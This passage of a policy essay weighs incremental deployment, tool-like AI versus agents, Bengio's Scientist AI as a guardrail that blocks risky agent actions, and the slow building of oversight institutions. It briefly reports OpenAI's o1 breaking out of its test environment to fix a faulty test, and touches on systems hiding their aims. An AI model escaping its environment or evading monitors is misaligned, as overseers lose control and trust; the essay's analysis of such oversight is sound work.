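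The American government then began to stage releases itself. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and objects to its unknown standards, obscure rules and disputed legal basis. Approval may depend on a company's relations with the government as well as on safety.

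These episodes looked like incremental deployment, with a restricted release followed by a wider one. But learning from a deployment also requires knowing what went wrong and being able to tell whether it has been fixed. California told Waymo what had gone wrong and that, before its cars can return to freeways, the company must show they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. Without published standards, an AI company can't learn from a rival's 19-day withdrawal what to test or repair. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about extraordinary measures applies here too, since the government acted through executive power and restricted the maker of a tool instead of the people who might misuse it.

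The withdrawals showed that a government can interrupt the release of a leading model within days. This is somewhat encouraging for officials who worry that competitive pressure makes staged release impossible. Interruptions would be more useful if officials used each one to answer a stated question.

### If advanced AI comes in 2035 or 2045

Waymo's freeway problem took roughly six months to complete one round of the loop. Starting in December 2026, that pace would allow about two rounds before the end of 2027, 18 before the end of 2035 and 38 before the end of 2045. The total could be much larger because different cities and industries can learn at the same time. But some rounds would take much longer, particularly in medicine and education, where harm can take years to appear.

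With only two rounds left, society would not learn much by widening access city by city. Giving defenders early access and reporting near misses would still be worthwhile, because both can begin to work within months and remain useful if the forecast is wrong.

An arrival date in the mid-2030s would leave time for much more incremental deployment. Regulators could see a repair fail, as California did, and still have years to demand a better one. Hospitals could compare several generations of a tool, and courts would have decided cases about who pays when AI causes harm. Forethought expects later arrival to go with slower takeoff. That would help with Toner's worst case, because people could deal with new threats a few at a time.

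The extra years would also give attackers better tools. If open models stay within a year of the leading ones, almost anyone who wants the hacking abilities of 2026's models will have had them for most of a decade by 2035. Restricted release could delay that access by only a small part of that time. The value of the delay would depend on what people did with it. A country that spent each delay arguing about the next restriction could have good rules for new models by 2035 but still be running the same old software in its water plants.

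How well incremental deployment works depends more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. Two decades of slow deployment could make most uses of AI as routine as commercial flying by 2045. But a company might still automate its research in 2044 and go from familiar systems to superintelligence within months, without releasing anything in between. People's experience with earlier systems would help them withstand cyberattacks and accidents, but it might be of little help in judging whether the new system was hiding its aims. The strategy could therefore work better with a gradual takeoff in 2035 than with an abrupt one in 2045.

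Companies could reduce this weakness by applying the same steps to their own use of AI. A new model might start with a few isolated research tasks and get access to more code and computing power only after outside inspectors had reviewed what it did. That would slow the research itself, so advocates of racing would resist it far more strongly than a slow rollout in hospitals. It would also give advocates of halting a reason to take incremental deployment seriously, because the first limited release would come before the point at which they expect people to lose control.

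## Narrow and tool-like AI

Companies can reduce the danger from AI by changing what kind they build, as well as by deploying it incrementally. Tool AI stays under people's direction because its makers have limited its generality or autonomy. For example, a navigation app recommends a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

### Three scales

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre rates AI systems on three scales:

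- Intelligence: a system is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.
- Generality: a system is strong if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it never trained for, and can learn new ones.
- Autonomy: a system is strong if it can carry out long tasks or take important actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong on all three scales. When he wrote in March 2025, he said only people had that combination. He would regulate AI according to how many of the scales it is strong on. Developers could freely train a system that is strong on one. The developer of a system strong on two would have to register it before training and get independent audits before release. If a system is strong on all three, a government would have to approve a safety plan before training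 began. Before release, the developer would have to include an off-switch that nobody could remove and guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, which in effect bans such systems for as long as nobody can give that guarantee.

The only models Aguirre would ban outright are those that take more than 10²⁷ operations to train, or more than 10²⁰ operations per second to run. The ban would last until countries agreed to lift it. The training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

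Some systems are easy to place on the scales and others are not:

| System | Strong intelligence? | Strong generality? | Strong autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4, answering questions in a chat window | No | Yes | No |
| A leading coding agent in late 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The first two rows follow Aguirre's own examples. He also lists "advanced coding assistants" as tool AI, a label that fits a program that suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept better than it fits an agent that spends hours writing, running and correcting software by itself. Code can control almost anything connected to a computer, and the model underneath such an agent can usually do much else. Both facts weaken the argument its maker could make that the agent is narrow because it only writes code.

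Chatbots have also become harder to classify. A company can run its chatbot and its coding agent on the same model, with different software around each. Since Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, that model would be strong on autonomy even when a customer only asks it questions. His rules therefore have to apply to models rather than products. In early 2025 the rules would mostly have stopped companies from building something new, but now companies would probably have to withdraw agents that customers already use, or get approval for them.

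Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one scale tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be particularly difficult to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid answering questions about what to do.

### From Google Maps to AI services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as a safer route to AGI. The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that were good for people. Karnofsky thought that even a solution that seemed airtight would probably end in disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

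Karnofsky pointed to Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent with the same ability would also drive the route. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate this calculation from the instruction to act on it, and leave that instruction out so that the software only reports the answer. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it rather than going to get it.

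He was right that the steps can be separated. In many of today's agents, a language model writes a command and another program runs it, so a developer can require a person's approval before the command runs. His argument that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone is weaker now. Google's programmers chose how Maps scores a route, but a large neural network's rule for scoring plans comes from training and may not be the one its developers intended.

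The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes an economic case against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Having a person approve every action slows the process. If human review takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed. The relative delay also grows as AI gets faster. A ten-minute check adds about 17% to a job that takes the AI an hour, but it makes a one-minute job eleven times as long.

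The person may also stop being useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Similarly, a medical trial that doctors can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. Because an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question, the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

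That last argument is about ability and leaves out safety, and it assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, before any training in taking actions, so a tool might keep most of an agent's intelligence. The economic argument is stronger, because a customer may prefer an agent even if it is no cleverer than a tool.

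A tool AI might even recommend its own conversion into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The user could refuse, but would knowingly be accepting a worse plan.

Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes how AI could do almost everything people want without a single general agent. In his model, developers build many specialised services, including some that help design and test new ones, so the collection can grow to cover nearly any task. AI would then speed up its own development through the work of many systems and people, rather than through one system rewriting itself in pursuit of a long-term goal. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules and another to predict side effects,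 and leave its own scientists to decide what to test.

Drexler's model shows that people could get general abilities from limited parts, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep the parts separate. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler saying that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted. The post adds that anyone who can build a well-behaved general AI out of tools can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

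Aguirre wants AI built from separate components, much like Drexler's services, with people able to follow what passes between them. He accepts that this might take more engineering than training one enormous network. He thinks a limit on computing power would help, because companies that couldn't train a bigger model would have more reason to build systems out of parts.

### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, or "affordances". Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only output would be probabilities.

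Its two main parts would be a world model, which would produce possible explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which would weigh them to answer questions. Asked whether a new drug would prevent strokes, for example, it might consider several explanations of the existing trial results and give a probability of 30%, but it would not try to persuade a doctor to prescribe the drug.

Scientist AI would also be trained differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue text as a person would and may therefore pick up people's aims and dishonesty. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a statement. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The system would record that the company said so and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

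Bengio and colleagues want people to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail on AI agents. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this would cause serious harm, and block it if the chance was too high. It could do this much faster than a human overseer, which avoids much of the bottleneck Gwern describes. But it would have to recognise harmful plans made by an agent that might be as capable as Scientist AI.

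The project has two schedules because its designers don't know when dangerous agents will arrive. In the short term, they plan to turn an existing leading model into a guardrail by training it further. In the longer term, they want to train a new system from scratch, which they expect to be much safer because it would not be built on a model that had learned to imitate people. They are working on both at once so they can use whatever is ready when it is needed. Few technical plans handle an uncertain date by preparing a weaker version quickly while developing a stronger one.

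Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop the idea. Its main result of 2026 is a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument depends on never rewarding the system for what happens after people act on its predictions. Suppose the system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because its customers panic. If training rewarded the system when its predictions came true, it could learn to make predictions that cause the events they describe. LawZero's method trains only on data collected beforehand, so the system would get no reward for causing the failure.

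The paper then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

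Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require many false judgements that all fit together, which very few predictors would make by accident. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harm. These arguments are reasonable, but the result depends on both numbers, and in July 2026 the experiments to test the assumptions were still proposals. The paper also specifies what the method for separating facts from people's statements must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of an agent built on top of the predictor.

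That last gap matters because a predictor would be easy to turn into part of an agent. Bengio's group acknowledged in 2025 that a user could ask Scientist AI how to achieve some goal, carry out its answer, report what happened and ask again. The user and the predictor would then form an agent, even if the predictor had no goals.

In its own account of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring leading AI models and mentions research on extending it to agents. Later in July, LawZero announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components at scale. Scientist AI made theoretical progress in 2026, but it is still much closer to a research programme than a product.

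### Why a short deadline favours agents

AI agents are already on sale and improving quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much real freelance work AI agents can do. Agents attempt projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

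The index measures ability rather than sales, but it shows why agents sell. A client who wants an animation or a set of architectural drawings would rather receive the finished work than good advice on producing it. Tools are still needed because the best agent fails on more than half the projects, and someone has to identify the failures. That need will shrink if the success rate keeps rising.

Customers have adopted autonomous agents without waiting for proof that they are safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an old prediction that society would reject such agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe, and reports that it has not come true.

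A company that expects automated AI research in 2027 has little reason to wait for an alternative that may take years to develop fully. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that most attempts to make AI safe by design depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. A company that adopted such an approach would give up methods it knows will work, just when it believed the race was about to be decided.

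If only one company held back from selling agents, it would gain little, because its customers could buy them from a rival. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop this. Karnofsky answered the same objection to tool AI in 2012. He said that someone willing to release an agent to gain power would probably ignore any theory of how to make it safe, so people would need security measures to stop the release. This is a good reply to researchers who want to design safe agents, but it means accepting that offering a safer tool isn't enough.

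Some advocates of halting AI development reject tool-like AI as an alternative for a technical reason. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. In their view, training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and so more like an agent. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. This is evidence about models trained to complete difficult tasks, but weaker evidence about AlphaFold or a system like Scientist AI that would get no reward for completing tasks.

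### Choosing tools because time is short

Aguirre sees short timelines as a reason to choose tool AI. He expected AGI within years rather than decades, and he recommends tool AI and strict limits on everything more dangerous. Miotti's plan for ControlAI combines similar measures. If governments stop companies from building AGI, people will want to know what they are giving up, and Aguirre answers that tools can provide nearly all of the same benefits.

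AlphaFold supports Aguirre's argument. It used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so even a very low limit on computing would leave room for systems like it. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if no larger models followed. On this view, society could do without AGI by using the kinds of AI it already has.

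Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to find, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks waiting is still right because people can build AGI later, once they can do it safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster. He adds that almost everyone would still get the benefits. This overlooks people who are already old or seriously ill, who would die before the benefits arrived if they were delayed by twenty years. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if the risk of disaster outweighs what those people would lose.

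Aguirre's version of tool AI mainly needs new laws, whereas Scientist AI needs new science, so a short deadline affects them differently. Aguirre worries that full regulation of AGI would come too late, noting that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, so he orders his measures by how quickly they could take effect. He would start by making developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. Courts could apply these rules before regulators had written detailed standards, though the international limit on computing would need bodies to enforce it.

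Liability also addresses the problem of competition. A company that voluntarily sells only tools loses customers to rivals that sell agents. If every company has to pay for the damage its agents do, agents become more expensive, and tools have a better chance of competing on price.

Even with these limits, tool AI could do a great deal of harm. In his chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre lists scams, manipulation, job losses and help with making weapons. He asks whether people could manage these tools and answers "a clear...maybe". A narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses might be more dangerous than a mediocre general assistant, so he would regulate some narrow systems more strictly than their scores alone suggest.

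### If advanced AI comes in 2035 or 2045

If companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, they are unlikely to have a fully tested Scientist AI first. They could still adapt an existing model into a guardrail by then, and they already have many narrow tools. Governments could pass liability laws in that time, although most would have to move faster than usual.

If advanced AI arrived in 2035, researchers would have about nine years to prepare. They could train Scientist AI at increasing sizes, use it to monitor agents that people could still control, and compare its warnings with what happened. Inspectors would then have evidence from several generations of the system before they had to certify it for more dangerous work.

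Mathematical proof could also become more useful. Aguirre hopes engineers will be able to prove that an AI has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 he thought this was possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make it much easier. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Engineers would still have to define precisely what "a person can shut it down" means for a system that might persuade the person not to, because a proof of the wrong statement would be little help.

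But agents would also have nine more years to become part of ordinary business. Companies might reorganise their work so that no employee can approve each step. Staff who rarely overrule an AI may lose the skill to notice when they should, as drivers can when they always follow a navigation app. Returning to tools in 2035 might then require hospitals and banks to rebuild systems they depend on, whereas today it would mostly require companies to give up products that are only a year or two old.

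By 2045, both the science and the commercial pressure would have had two decades to develop. Limits introduced early might not last that long. Aguirre expects a cap on computing to become harder to maintain within about ten years, as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or replace it with direct tests of what a model can do.

Using only tools for a long time could itself be dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that better forecasting and planning tools would give agents a sudden boost whenever they arrived. It even suggests developing agents sooner, while the tools available to them are weaker. That follows only if agents are coming anyway and twenty years of better tools would help them more than it would help the people guarding against them. Neither is certain, but the argument shows that a ban on agents would have to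 last as long as the tools kept improving.

Whether extra time helps tools or agents more depends first on how much a customer loses by choosing a tool. Researchers could measure this by giving the same freelance projects to an agent and to a person using a tool, counting the cost of checking and fixing the agent's work. Liability or insurance could easily make up the difference if the person with the tool cost 10% more, but even a strict law would be under constant pressure if the person cost ten times as much.

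The value of certifying a tool also depends on how hard it is to turn that tool into an agent. If anyone can do it in an afternoon by connecting the certified model to a simple program, the certificate means little, however many years went into it. AlphaFold would be very hard to convert because it handles only proteins. A general predictor would be much easier to convert, so the most useful tools are likely to need the most protection against this.

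Longer timelines would probably help Scientist AI as a guardrail, since each new agent is another system it could check. But they would favour agents over tools by default, because agents already have strong commercial appeal and LawZero's alternative has yet to be proven at scale. Extra time would help bring about a world that relies mainly on tools only if governments introduced liability or limits early enough for companies to build their businesses around them.

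## Institutions that take decades to build

Limits on AI agents, and liability for the harm they do, depend on the people who enforce them. Courts and regulators can enforce rules within a country, but an international limit on computing needs inspectors whom rival governments will let in. Organisations like these can take decades to build, so short AI timelines seem to rule them out.

Three kinds of institution matter most here, along with some trust between rival states. A treaty with inspection lets outsiders check whether a country is keeping its promises. A regulator with technical staff can test a company's claims instead of accepting them. A standards body defines a proper safety test, so that two inspectors would reach the same verdict. Trust usually grows as each state watches the other keep small promises before relying on a large one.

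Founding an institution is much quicker than making it effective. Governments can found an agency by signing a document, but it becomes effective once it would probably catch a serious violation and somebody would act on what it found.

### How long nuclear inspection took

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a speech to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, less than four years later, which was quick for a body that included both the United States and the Soviet Union. But at first its inspectors had little to inspect. Governments put individual reactors or shipments of fuel under its supervision, often because a supplier insisted, and the agency did not supervise the rest of their nuclear work.

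The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that reveal whether any has gone missing. The IAEA settled the standard terms for these full safeguards in 1971, more than 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

Even then, inspectors mostly checked what a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, though countries can decline to sign it. Nuclear inspection therefore took four, 17 or 43 years to develop, depending on what inspectors had to be able to do. Counting from 1946, when the United States proposed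 an earlier plan for international control that failed, would add seven years to each figure.

France and China both tested their first bombs between the founding of the IAEA and the signing of the treaty. Full safeguards came too late for those two countries, but they weren't useless. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do, though historians can argue about how much the treaty contributed. An AI treaty that arrived late could do similar good only if the first superintelligence hadn't already determined the outcome.

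For years, some advocates of AI governance have wanted to copy the IAEA. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed calls for an AI body modelled on either the IAEA or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These two kinds of body take very different amounts of time to set up. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, two years after governments founded it. It could move quickly because it reviews research and doesn't inspect anything. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI that is much more like the climate panel than the IAEA, since it can tell governments what AI can do but has no right to enter a data centre.

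### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

The nearest thing to an arms-control negotiation on AI concerns weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human deciding. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, agreed in November 2013 to start discussing them. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many countries had wanted them to.

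If the weapons talks finish on time, they will have taken about 15 years to produce a text. About as much time passed between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. But the nuclear negotiators could already rely on an inspectorate, and the weapons talks have produced nothing similar.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told ABC News that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The rules of the talks probably matter as much as the pace of diplomacy. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on limits, and campaign groups say most countries supported work on a new treaty. The groups accuse Russia and the United States, which want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons, of blocking stronger language. Another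 ten years would not remove that obstacle unless those governments changed their positions.

Fear can change minds quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued about a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed one less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Urgency produced a useful treaty, but it left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory. It banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has still not taken effect.

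### Laws and pledges made in months

Domestic rules on AI have moved much faster. In January 2025, a California senator introduced the bill that became SB 53, and the law took effect a year later. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

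The New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must register with the state if their annual revenue is above $500 million. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

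New York has also begun to create the offices it needs. Its registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The office that runs the portal belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could similarly exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Using an existing institution's legal powers and secure systems could save years, but it doesn't supply people who know how to inspect a model.

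The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is faster still. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed it on September 29, 2026. By mid-October the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The Accord had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on December 3, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later.

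| Institution | Work began | Founded or in force | When outsiders can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 1953 | 1957 (agency), 1970 (treaty) | From 1971 for declared material, and after 1997 for some hidden sites |
| Autonomous weapons accord | 2013 | Text due in 2028 | Undecided |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | No routine outside audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Early 2025 | January 2027 | Companies report incidents to the state |
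| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027 | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | September 2026 | Auditors hired by the end of 2026, with no date to finish |

### What the quick measures leave out

The AI laws that passed quickly did so partly because legislators had removed some requirements. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 passed without either provision. An Illinois law does include the audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them of large AI developers. The audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect, which is sensible because someone first has to decide what auditors should look for.

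New York will learn mostly from disasters. Under its law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. An AI regulator that heard only about casualties would miss the kind of early warning that California got from Waymo's near misses. Bot Mutiny also points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

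The Accord is weaker than any of the state laws because nobody has to obey it. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* he applies the tests those agreements had to meet, which were that they be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so nobody can show that a company has violated the pact by not adopting them. Martin also argues that the pact leaves commercial incentives unchanged, because a company will move money and computing power from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety is worth as much to it as the next dollar spent on capability. The December dates make the promises more specific, but The Jerusalem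 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to hold the board review.

Martin found one firm commitment in the Accord, which is that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. A standards body could grow out of those meetings, but its members would start by writing their own rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord already lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

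Stopgaps can also last longer than intended. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies that made similar promises to the Biden administration that year intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Three years later, Congress had passed no such regulations, and the next president accepted another set of promises, which Martin considers less detailed. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Accepting a weak measure in 2026 would be reasonable if somebody were using the time to build a stronger one.

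### Emergency powers and emergency treaties

People who expect advanced AI to arrive before new institutions can be built need an alternative. Advocates of racing mostly turn to emergency action by the state. Aschenbrenner's proposal for a single government project is the most complete version, and the idea also appealed to some participants in the Two Moonshots exercise at RAND.

Emergency action is quick because it uses existing agencies, so it depends on what those agencies can already do when the emergency starts. A president can order an investigation in an afternoon, but experienced investigators take much longer to train. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI also saw the need to prepare in advance. They wanted the government to have rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan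 before the crisis.

The deterrence plan from Hendrycks and colleagues also avoids the wait for a treaty, because it relies on threats of sabotage. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that it would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes dangerous enough to attack. He says each government would have to watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. His point about targets is weaker against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues include and which are easier than bombing. His point about misreading is stronger, and it means that even deterrence would need something like an inspectorate.

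Advocates of halting AI development propose a treaty as soon as possible, and MIRI's draft allows only 120 days for declaring large clusters of chips. The history of nuclear arms control suggests that governments could sign such a treaty quickly if they were frightened enough, but that finding any chips they had hidden would take far longer.

A hasty treaty might still work for a while. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could start with a short list of buildings, much as the IAEA started with a few reactors. But as training methods improve, smaller clusters that are easier to hide would become dangerous, so the treaty would weaken unless the inspectorate improved at least as fast. Signing quickly would mostly give countries more time to build that inspectorate, which is slow work.

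### Whether AGI makes government capacity unnecessary

A belief in imminent AGI can also become a reason to tear institutions down. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes about DOGE, the Trump administration's effort, led at first by Elon Musk, to cut staff and agencies. He describes talking to someone close to the project but not formally part of it. When Farrell suggested that removing the government's capacity to make decisions would weaken the country, the person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, that this didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

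Farrell thinks that reply follows from what many people in AI say. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. If a data centre will soon hold a country's worth of geniuses, the agencies that choose which scientists to fund seem expensive and outdated. On this view, DOGE was only a beginning, because most human institutions are losing their value anyway.

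In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the picture of government behind this argument, in which a bureaucracy exists to carry out orders from the top and each layer of staff distorts them. On that view, AI agents would be better officials because they would do exactly as they were told. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time deciding between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. During the Depression, for example, the agency running America's public works had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and immediate help for the unemployed. A more intelligent adviser could predict the results of each choice but could not settle which mattered more, because that is a political question.

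This objection applies to an adviser of any ability, but some of their others depend on the weaknesses of language models and will lose force as the models improve. They are also careful not to overstate AGI's role in the cuts. It was one of many justifications, and the evidence that it influenced particular people includes a single paraphrased conversation.

The case for dismantling agencies is weak even for someone who accepts the short timeline. If AGI is two years away, there is no time to set up and train new agencies, so the existing ones will have to test the systems, negotiate with China and decide which powers to hand over. The date that Farrell's acquaintance gave has now come. AI has improved enormously, and both New York and the White House have responded by setting up new bodies staffed by people. A believer in DOGE could answer that old agencies obstruct the use of AI, and that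 AI will make it cheap to rebuild any that are needed. AI might well make rebuilding faster, but the government would first need experts to check that the AI is trustworthy.

People who want to keep government capacity can still support changing how agencies work. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes DOGE from reformers who want to give officials more freedom to solve problems and respond to the public. Such reform could shorten lead times without losing expertise. Dismantling agencies is much harder to reverse. The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, on a speech about DOGE by the political theorist Danielle Allen, observes that few people imagine putting things back as they were, even if the will exists. If AGI came in 2040 instead of 2026, the government would have gone 14 years without the capacity it gave up.

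### Riding out the arrival of AGI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND proposal from April 2026, is meant to avoid depending on when AGI arrives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and on keeping as many long-term choices open as possible, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

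The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union gradually made their nuclear rivalry more stable. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the country's AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not cripple it, and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain by striking first or by using a temporary lead in AI. Both measures would be useful with or without a treaty.

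As an alternative to deterrence, Mazarr would scatter, hide and defend data centres and protect vital infrastructure, while investing enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that these promises could not remove suspicion on their own, but they would give the two governments a small commitment to keep before they tried larger ones. He argues that the Cold War stayed stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by attacking first.

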